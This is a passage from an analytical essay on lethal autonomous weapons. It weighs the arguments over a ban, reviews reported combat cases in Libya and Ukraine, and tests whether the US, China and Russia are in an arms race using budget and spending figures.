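Human Rights Watch (2012) objects that machines lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. Arkin's robots would not panic as soldiers can, but they would not feel pity either. Ganascia and colleagues doubt that anyone can program the rules Arkin wants machines to follow. But in his later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow grants that the usual criticisms don't show that autonomous weapons could never tell soldiers from civilians, or that using them in restricted roles would always be unethical. He thinks the case against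 them has to rest on a deeper principle about respect for the people they attack. Simpson and Müller reply that ideas of respect change with familiarity, and that few people now think artillery is a more disrespectful way to kill than fighting face to face.

Wallach, whose book Ganascia and colleagues had cited against precaution, did not accept the humanitarian argument. In *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots*, a reply to a New York Times article, he wrote that pointing to situations where machines might act better than soldiers "totally misses the central point". A response in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* adds that if software can distinguish civilians from combatants, soldiers can use it to help decide when to fire. Armies could then get much of the benefit while leaving the decision to a person.

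Software like this protects civilians only if commanders want to protect them. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in Ukraine in 2025, a 120% rise in casualties from the year before. Some Russian pilots hunted civilians with drones that gave them a clear picture and full control. People were flying those drones, so the figures do not show how autonomous weapons would behave, but the attacks illustrate why better sensors will not help when the attacker intends to kill civilians.

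### Keep pace with rivals

Simpson's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* was a separate reply to the open letter, published the same day. He agreed that the world would be better if autonomous weapons never existed. But most of the signatories came from the West, and he thought Western countries should not give up the weapons unless their rivals were bound too. He asked whether the Americans of the late 1940s should have refused to develop a good rifle because the Kalashnikov was going to reach the wrong hands. He also expected that a country would need its own swarm to defend itself against an enemy's.

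Simpson thought a ban might hold for large, advanced weapons, because few countries can build them and outsiders can see the factories and tests. He thought it would fail for weapons that people can build in a basement. This is nearly the opposite of the compromise that Russell and his opponents discussed in 2019, which would have outlawed only small drones, the weapons Russell considered most dangerous. Russell replies that a basement workshop cannot make millions of drones.

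The US government now argues for speed in military AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued a strategy describing military AI as a race for the foreseeable future (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and told officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what their makers and users want.

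Hegseth ordered the department to be able to field new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. His orders also let a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive requirements that are not in statute, and they require contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". One of the first seven projects, Swarm Forge, tries out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.

The memo covers military AI in general, including office software, and does not mention a weapons treaty, but its reasoning applies to one. Someone who follows it can accept premises 1 and 2, and even premise 3, that racing is dangerous, but still believe that losing the race would be worse. On that view, premise 6 fails because the ban's drawbacks would be too great. Hegseth did not estimate the risk of racing or of losing, so the memo provides little evidence for that judgement.

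The Russian government is also afraid of falling behind, but it objects mainly to who would write the rules. In a June working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) complained that standards for "responsible" military AI would give one group of countries complete freedom while holding back those it considers "undesirable". It called talk of prohibitions premature until states agree on definitions. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told a UN committee in October 2025 that there were "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. He added that AI weapons can be more accurate than human operators, as Arkin argues, but left out Arkin's conditions.

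Russia rejects premises 6 and 7. Its concern about unfair rules has some basis, since countries that are ahead in a technology sometimes write rules that suit them. But Russia's paper is inconsistent about reliability, which it lists among the advantages of military AI but calls too subjective when other countries want to discuss it as a safeguard.

Both governments are also far from the kind of regulation Simpson and Müller had in mind, which needs a public standard of reliability and thorough testing before anyone uses a weapon. Russia wants each state to decide how people should control its weapons, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A diplomat who gives up on a ban would therefore not easily get agreement on strict licensing either.

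Advocates of a ban reply that countries can negotiate instead of disarming alone. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute in 2026, argues that an unrestrained race would be very expensive and could make future conflicts more likely. He thinks governments unwilling to sign a treaty could start with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs, because even rivals have an interest in avoiding escalation that neither intended. This is a good reply to Hegseth only if Russia and China would keep their side of an agreement.

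### A country under attack

Ukraine has a stronger argument for autonomous weapons than either great power does. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot, but it does not stop a drone that can finish the attack by itself. A country that gave up such weapons while fighting off a larger invader would lose ground and soldiers immediately, while the benefits of a ban would come later and go mostly to other people.

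Ukraine could do some of this without full autonomy. Terminal guidance is enough if the pilot can choose a target before the link fails. A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone can also replace the radio link. According to the Lieber Institute, Russia has used such drones since mid-2025, and the pilot keeps control even under heavy jamming. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly, and terminal guidance doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. In those cases, a drone that searches for its own targets has an advantage.

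How much Ukraine would lose therefore depends on the treaty. A complete ban would take away drones that hunt for tanks on their own. The Red Cross would allow these drones within limits but prohibit autonomous drones that target people. The draft rules that CCW members were discussing in September 2025 were weaker still. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticizes them for not prohibiting anti-personnel autonomous weapons, a step the campaign group considers critical for protecting civilians.

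Russell would add that Ukrainian soldiers would be safer if Russia gave up these weapons as well, but that gives Ukraine a reason to accept a treaty only if it also binds Russia.

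## What autonomous weapons have done in war so far

News outlets have reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon at least three times: in Libya in 2020, near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in 2024, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026. Each report concerned a small explosive drone, which is much closer than a ship's missile defence to what the 2015 signatories feared. The evidence is weakest for Libya.

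### Libya

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, using Turkish weapons, began driving the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the panel, operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's paragraphs on the attacks, which made headlines.

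The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. A drone that can work without a link to a pilot may still have had one, with the pilot watching. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir anti-aircraft systems of Haftar's forces, although The Verge, a technology news site, took it to mean his soldiers. Rockets and howitzers were also firing at the same troops.

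Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the UN panel's report. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way but that nobody knew whether it had. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the drone's software could attack vehicles and people. After the report came out, STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had a commercial reason to make both statements.

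As Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 attacking on its own looks exactly like one controlled by a pilot, so witnesses on the ground cannot tell which they saw. Investigators need the drone's hardware or software. Nobody produced either for Libya, but Ukraine says it has such evidence for Zaporizhzhia.

### How jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. If a jammer drowns out the signals, the drone crashes or drifts off course. Hills and distance can also break the link, which *Defining Autonomy*, the 2026 CSIS paper, calls a tether. The paper estimates that it takes three to six people to carry out a single strike with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. Pilots of these drones have become prime targets.

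Armies have responded by letting software control more of the flight, starting with the final approach. Some vehicles carry jammers, so a pilot may lose the link to the drone just as it closes in. The pilot can instead mark a target while the link still works, and machine-vision software stores the target's image and steers the drone towards it, even if it moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of this kind of terminal guidance to the Lancet-3 drone in the second half of 2023. Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

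The link can also fail before the pilot has seen a target. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. A drone that loses its link this early has to navigate on its own, often without satellite navigation, which the enemy can also jam. It can do this by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

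A drone that has lost its link to its operator can still reach a fixed target such as a refinery. A truck will have moved, so the drone can hit one only if its software searches for a truck and selects it as a target. A drone that does this meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though the army may only have wanted a drone that jamming could not stop.

Autonomous navigation has brought large military gains. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Ukrainian units then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers could learn to use the new functions in half an hour to a day. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial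 interest in the results, and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. People had also chosen these drones' targets, so the figures offer little evidence of how well software chooses them.

Jamming also makes other weapons that work without radio more useful. Both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which are simpler. The Institute for the Study of War dates Russia's effective use of fibre-optic drones to mid-2024, a year earlier than the Lieber Institute does.

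### Drones with a pilot still involved

Ukraine's AI-guided interceptors are small drones that chase and ram Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Their software can find and follow a target, but a person still makes the final decision. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of Maria Varenikova's report for The New York Times, describes a test she watched of one interceptor, the P1-Sun. The software spotted a decoy long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, told the system to follow the decoy and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to order the kill.

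SkyFall, which makes the P1-Sun, trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. The company counted dozens of AI-assisted hits between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall. Another Ukrainian company, MaXon, has automated 95% of the interception process, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, but an operator still selects the target and authorises the attack. SkyFall is testing interceptors that would launch by themselves when radar detects a raid. If they also attacked without approval, they would be autonomous, though few supporters of a ban would object to their use against other machines.

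SkyFall is also quietly testing software that picks out people. In the same forest, its employees walked around posing as Russian soldiers. A drone's targeting system locked onto one of them and waited for the pilot's order to strike or stand down. It would be technically simple to let the drone strike without that order.

The pilot's role is less clear with the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 investigation, gives its price as $6,000 and its range as more than 100 kilometres. Nine of the 13 strike videos the investigators analysed showed attacks more than 80 kilometres behind the front.

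George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that the Hornet can recognise a truck and select it as a target even with no connection to the pilot, which would make it autonomous. But he added that the precise role of AI was unclear, and neither the manufacturer nor the Ukrainian army would explain it. The Hornet also has antennas in its wings, and a Russian blogger reported that its control signal is hidden among civilian wifi traffic. A pilot may therefore approve many of the strikes, with the software taking over only when the link fails, so the same drone could be semi-autonomous on some flights and autonomous on others.

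Ukraine announced a more ambitious system in May 2025, a "mother drone" that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Fedorov said it could find, identify and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous or effective the system was, because it was still in battlefield testing.

### Russian drones without a pilot

Russia has gone further with the V2U, a small winged drone that it launches from a catapult. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that it carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, who had examined recovered examples, said in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day on several parts of the front while training the software. The drones flew in groups of two to six, with differently coloured wings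 so that they could recognise one another.

In April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone. Ukrainian analysts found none of the parts an operator would need to control it, but did find a computer powerful enough to recognise targets. The drones also kept flying and selecting targets where jamming was heavy. CSIS wrote that Russia continued to use the V2U despite civilian casualties.

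*Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that the V2U has come closest. The two papers share an author, Kateryna Bondar, and differ mostly because they apply different standards. End-to-end autonomy means that a commander gives the drone a goal and it works out everything else, including the route and the method of attack. A weapon can fall well short of that and still meet the Pentagon's definition.

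The best-documented deaths involve another Russian drone, the Molniya, which resembles a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026, one flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider names the three civilians it killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times what Ukrainian investigators and drone experts found. The Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of them sending radio signals. In the wreckage, the investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are easy to buy through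 resellers.

Ukraine encrypts its own targeting software so that Russia cannot copy it, but the data on the Russian module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found stored images of the terrain, which the drone used to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it would attack, including propane tanks.

The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. The Nvidia module is weaker evidence of autonomy, because terminal guidance also needs a computer and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Ukrainian general describes a Shahed with this module as a weapon that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes" without commands. Confirming that description would require evidence from the drone's software.

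The code is the most important evidence from Zaporizhzhia, but the public has to rely on what officials of a country at war said it contained. Nvidia confirmed the model of the computer from photographs of two other drones, which had not exploded. Meduza noted that Kramer's article does not seem to show any remains of the fatal drone.

### Did the Zaporizhzhia drone choose its target?

According to Kramer, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, only when it got close. Other accounts suggest that the drone searched for a target on its own. Katola (2026) ran under the headline *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described deaths "without a human in the loop".

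A drone that roamed the city and attacked anything on a list would clearly be an autonomous weapon. In Kramer's version, the answer depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software decided only which part to hit. The Pentagon would probably call that semi-autonomous, because it is close to terminal guidance. If the target was a propane tank, the operators chose only a type of object and where to look for it, and the software selected the individual tank. In that case, the drone was an autonomous weapon with a very small search area. It would help to know whether the drone would have attacked propane tanks it passed on the way.

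The Red Cross definition is similarly hard to apply. Its 2021 statement, also reproduced by Rešlová, says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The Russian operators knew which petrol station the drone would attack and that it would strike during the flight, but not which object it would hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the drone a "preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track certain objects.

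On either reading, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The software does not appear to have selected the three victims, who died because the drone flew into a wall. The strike is therefore consistent with Gisel's statement in August that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons being used against people. Bondar claimed only that it was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI.

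### Ukraine's test against soldiers

A Ukrainian test in 2024 came closer to the letter's example of a quadcopter that searches for people and kills them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut and reports that it killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

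The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer who told it to New Scientist two years later at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal treats it as possibly true. The drones sent no video, so someone must have learned of the two deaths another way. If the story is accurate, the drones killed people and were autonomous by any of the definitions above.

Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they found in the area. The software therefore did not have to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Its task was much easier than making the legal judgements that Ganascia and colleagues had in mind.

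Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing other drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from them there.

The table below lists the cases roughly from least to most autonomous. It omits Libya because nobody knows which mode the Kargu-2 was in.

| Weapon | What people decided | What software decided | Autonomous? |
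|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | The target and the whole flight | Nothing about the target | No |
| Lancet-3 with machine vision | The target | How to follow and hit it | No |
| P1-Sun interceptor | Which drone to chase, and the final order | Detection, pursuit and impact | No |
| Hornet | The area, and possibly each strike | Recognition of vehicles, and possibly the choice among them | Unclear |
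| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | One petrol station | Which object to hit there | Arguably |
| V2U | Where to send it | Which target to attack | Probably |
| "Terminator mode" quadcopters | The area | Everything after launch | Yes, if the manufacturer is right |

### How common these weapons are

Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, and a typical mission still has a pilot for each drone. Most drones without a pilot fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025 alone. A standard Shahed has no pilot, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses where it will hit.

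The clearest figures on AI-enhanced drones are from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly two million drones in all, so the purchase equalled about 0.5% of production. That figure overstates the share of autonomous weapons, because people still made the decisions to attack, according to the March 2025 CSIS study. The share has presumably risen since. But Russia was launching only about 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month in 2025, based on Beskrestnov's estimate of 30 to 50 a day, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

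### How reliable they are

The published success rates are close to the 80% that Russell considers adequate for a weapon. CSIS gives 70–80% for drones with autonomous navigation, and a Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's rate "above 80%". The channel has no reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but its figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it counted as a success. None of these figures measures how often software picks the wrong target.

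Individual failures are better documented. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian developer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Better cameras and the optimism of the manufacturers CSIS interviewed may each explain some of the gap. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the Russian drones failed to explode, and one could not get round a building.

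This record still supports premise 1 for attacks on vehicles, fuel tanks and other objects with a distinctive shape. Both armies want such weapons and keep testing them in combat despite the errors. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, and it expected cheaper piloted drones to remain necessary in the coming months.

The evidence that autonomous weapons can attack people selectively is much weaker. Ganascia and colleagues doubted that software could judge what was happening around a target, and none of these drones has demonstrated that ability. SkyFall's software can find a man walking in a forest clearing, but telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remains a major challenge.

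## Whether states are in an arms race

Premise 2 of the case for a ban is that if one major power develops autonomous weapons, its rivals will race to do the same. Guterres and Spoljaric think a race has already begun, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to win one in his January strategy. But Scharre opened his 2021 article with "There is no AI arms race." They disagree partly because they use the term differently. Scharre's definition includes numbers, so his answer can be checked against more recent figures.

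### Wallace's test

The definition comes from Michael Wallace's 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation", which asked whether arms races lead to war. As *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports it, an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military outlays of two or more countries. The growth must come from competition between them, so buying more tanks mainly to keep a factory open doesn't count. Wallace also applied the term only to countries with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

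He took 4–5% a year, after inflation, as the normal growth rate of military spending. In an arms race the rate is above 10% and can reach 20–25%. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5% annual growth and in about three years at 25%.

Wallace wanted to separate arms races from ordinary modernisation, in which armed forces routinely replace old equipment, often with a particular enemy in mind. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually fast growth in spending or forces. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

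Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but that military AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7% of a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre admitted that such estimates are crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles, but he thought the figure was far too small for an arms race.

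This is good evidence that AI was not driving up the defence budget in 2020. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in a single year, total spending would have risen by only 0.7%. But Wallace's test is about growth, and the figure is a share of one year's budget. A small programme can grow very fast, and Scharre gave no figures for earlier years or for China.

Scharre also drew on Heather Roff, who had written that talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". A related objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and much of what an army does with it, such as scheduling repairs or translating documents, has little to do with weapons. This is a sound objection to the phrase "AI arms race" but a weaker one to "autonomous weapons race", because a drone that picks its own targets and explodes is plainly a weapon.

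### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that $53.6 billion of this was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means getting supplies to troops while an enemy tries to stop them. The year before, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems.

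Many reports led with a more dramatic number, the budget increase requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office the Pentagon set up in 2025 to speed up its drone purchases. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, an increase of about 24,000%.

That percentage is misleading because the office's job changed. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of the department's work on uncrewed systems, including purchases, training and maintenance. Much of this work was already funded elsewhere in the budget, so the office's budget can grow much faster than the department's total spending on uncrewed systems.

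The rise from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion, still fourfold in one year, is a fairer measure because both figures cover the whole department. It probably overstates the growth somewhat, since the 2027 category also includes logistics. Both figures also include remotely piloted drones, and the Pentagon has not said how much would go to weapons that select their own targets.

The $53.6 billion and DAWG's $54.6 billion are mostly the same money, so adding them would be a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the office requested $1 billion from the regular budget and $53.6 billion from a separate bill.

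The $53.6 billion is about 3.6% of the whole request, five times the share Scharre found for AI. But his figure covered only AI research, while this one includes airframes, spare parts and training, so comparing them doesn't show that spending on military AI has risen tenfold since 2020.

The growth in the whole defence budget is easier to compare with Wallace's thresholds. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the $1.5 trillion request was 42% larger than the current year's budget, which would be well above Wallace's upper range of 20–25%. But autonomous systems account for only about $40 billion of the roughly $440 billion increase, or 9%. The Pentagon also wanted tens of billions of dollars for munitions and critical minerals, and $17 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. If Congress had approved the full request,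 the United States might have met Wallace's growth condition, but mostly because of spending on things other than autonomous systems.

### What Congress has approved

Wallace measured outlays, which are what governments actually spend. By early December, Congress had approved almost none of the increase for autonomous systems.

The reason is that the Pentagon requested about 98% of DAWG's money through a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Republicans did not need any Democratic votes, but they could not agree among themselves. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the White House wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, while the plan that House Republicans presented in July had $60 billion. The House adopted that plan by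 two votes. The Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers.

The Republicans therefore had until January to pass the bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it an "open question" whether he had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for it. Coons expected the final defence budget to be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The current budget is a little over $1 trillion, so his forecast implies hardly any growth.

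The regular defence budget for 2027 was also unfinished. Congress passed a stopgap bill on 1 September to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). In early December the two chambers still disagreed about how to extend it, and the annual defence policy bill was still pending (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). A new stopgap would provide full-year funding for military construction, but not for the main defence bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*).

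Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee had drafted a defence bill that moved some drone spending into the regular budget. The committee's summary of the draft, *Defense, 2027*, lists an extra $3 billion for DAWG, about an eighteenth of what the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation but 13 times what the office received in 2026.

| Money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
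| Replicator, DAWG's predecessor, fiscal 2024 | $200 million | Approved |
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Autonomous systems, whole department, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Amount requested |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, regular budget | $1 billion | Requested, not approved |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Requested, not approved |
| Extra for DAWG in the Senate committee's draft | $3 billion | Not approved |

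The figure for Replicator comes from the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative*.

Even if the reconciliation money arrived, the Pentagon would not spend it all in 2027. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion piece, estimates that DAWG would have up to five years to commit it. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is less than $11 billion a year, below the $13.4 billion the Pentagon wanted for 2026. Congress also gave the Pentagon money through a reconciliation law in 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the department had committed only half of it almost a year later.

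The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, described items in the reconciliation request as "kind of a one time plus up". An arms race in Wallace's sense needs growth that continues as each side responds to the other, and spending could fall after a single large purchase. Funding also doesn't always produce weapons. Defense One describes drones in the Replicator programme with persistent technical faults, some of which were still only concepts when the Pentagon considered buying them.

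### China and Russia

An arms race needs at least two countries, and the evidence for the other two is much worse. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7% a year in the mid-2020s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which compiles the most widely used figures on military spending, estimated that China's spending also grew by 7% in 2024, to $314 billion. That is above Wallace's normal rate but below his 10% threshold.

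China's official military budget leaves out some spending, so its size is less certain than its growth rate. The institute's estimate is about a third higher than the official figure, and the Pentagon's estimate for the same year ranged from $330 billion to $450 billion. If the omitted spending is growing faster than the official budget, China could be closer to Wallace's threshold than it looks.

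The best public estimates of military AI spending are old. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put Chinese military spending on AI research in 2018 at between $300 million and $2.7 billion. In 2021, another team at the centre studied 343 AI contracts from the Chinese armed forces and state-owned arms companies, and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. The contracts were public and dated from 2020, so the estimate leaves out secret programmes and anything China has bought since.

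These figures suggest that China and the United States were spending amounts of a similar order around 2020, when Scharre was writing. They can't show whether China's spending has since grown by 5% or 50% a year. China has no equivalent of the $53.6 billion request, but this doesn't mean it has no comparable programme.

Russia's total military spending clearly grew at an abnormal rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it rose 38% in 2024, to $149 billion. But Russia was fighting a full-scale war and spent most of that money on soldiers, shells and replacements for lost equipment. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a race with the United States, which spent more than six times as much.

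There is no reliable estimate of what Russia spends on autonomous weapons, so the number it uses is a better guide. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia launched dozens of V2U drones a day in 2025, which implies a production line. However, this estimate comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and one estimate is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

### Whether each side is reacting to the other

Wallace's test also requires that rivalry cause the growth. The reasons officials give are some evidence of whether it does, but officials may choose the reasons most likely to persuade a parliament.

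Replicator is the clearest American example of a response to a rival. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 as a way to counter China with thousands of cheap drones. It was mainly a reaction to the number of ships, missiles and troops China has, not to Chinese autonomous weapons. This still counts as action and reaction, because an arms race does not require both sides to buy the same thing, but it is weaker evidence for premise 2, which is about autonomous weapons on both sides.

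When officials presented the much larger request for 2027, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. An army that copies a useful weapon from a friendly country is modernising rather than racing a rival. But the lesson is urgent partly because Russia is learning it too, and American planners presumably expect China to do the same.

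The United States also has domestic reasons for buying drones. Its $1 billion Drone Dominance programme plans to buy more than 300,000 small drones. In the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, Hegseth describes the programme as a way to expand the American drone industry by giving manufacturers steady orders. A stronger industry would help in a war with China, so the motive is not purely economic, but it is closer to the domestic causes that Wallace excluded.

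The Senate committee's explanatory statement mixes all of these. It names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, but it also cites low stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity and the slow use of lessons from recent wars. Readers can't tell from this list how much of the drone budget is a response to China.

China's official statements contain some evidence that it is reacting to the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused Washington of intensifying competition between major powers and warned that its own armed forces risked falling a technological generation behind. The white paper is now seven years old and the warning was about military technology in general, but it suggests that each government sees the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

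The best evidence of action and reaction comes from Russia and Ukraine, where jamming pushed both sides towards terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables. But these countries are at war, and people who warn of an arms race usually mean a peacetime one that might lead to war. The Ukrainian case shows how fast rivals can respond once they are fighting, but it is much less clear whether the United States and China would respond as fast without a war.

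### A competition in adoption

Scharre sees reason to worry even without an arms race. He describes a security dilemma in which countries try to adopt AI for military use before their rivals do. This competition can do harm without a large rise in spending, for example by tempting countries to cut back on testing.

On this view, the country that makes the best use of AI across its whole economy may gain more than the country that buys the most weapons. Scharre compares this to industrialisation, which led to Europe's military dominance. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by only 7%. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900.

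James Lewis, a technology specialist at the think tank CEPA, considers the phrase "arms race" a tool of political rhetoric, useful for demanding money or criticising whoever is in office. In earlier races, anyone could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. With AI, people can choose among research budgets, numbers of companies, chip production and many other measures, and "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". He also sees AI development as mainly a contest between private companies, most of which are not building weapons.

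Lewis is right that there is no agreed way to measure who leads in AI, but someone studying a race in autonomous weapons can, at least in principle, count those weapons without measuring AI as a whole. He also calls AI a software tool that is "not easily made lethal", which is hard to defend after the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia.

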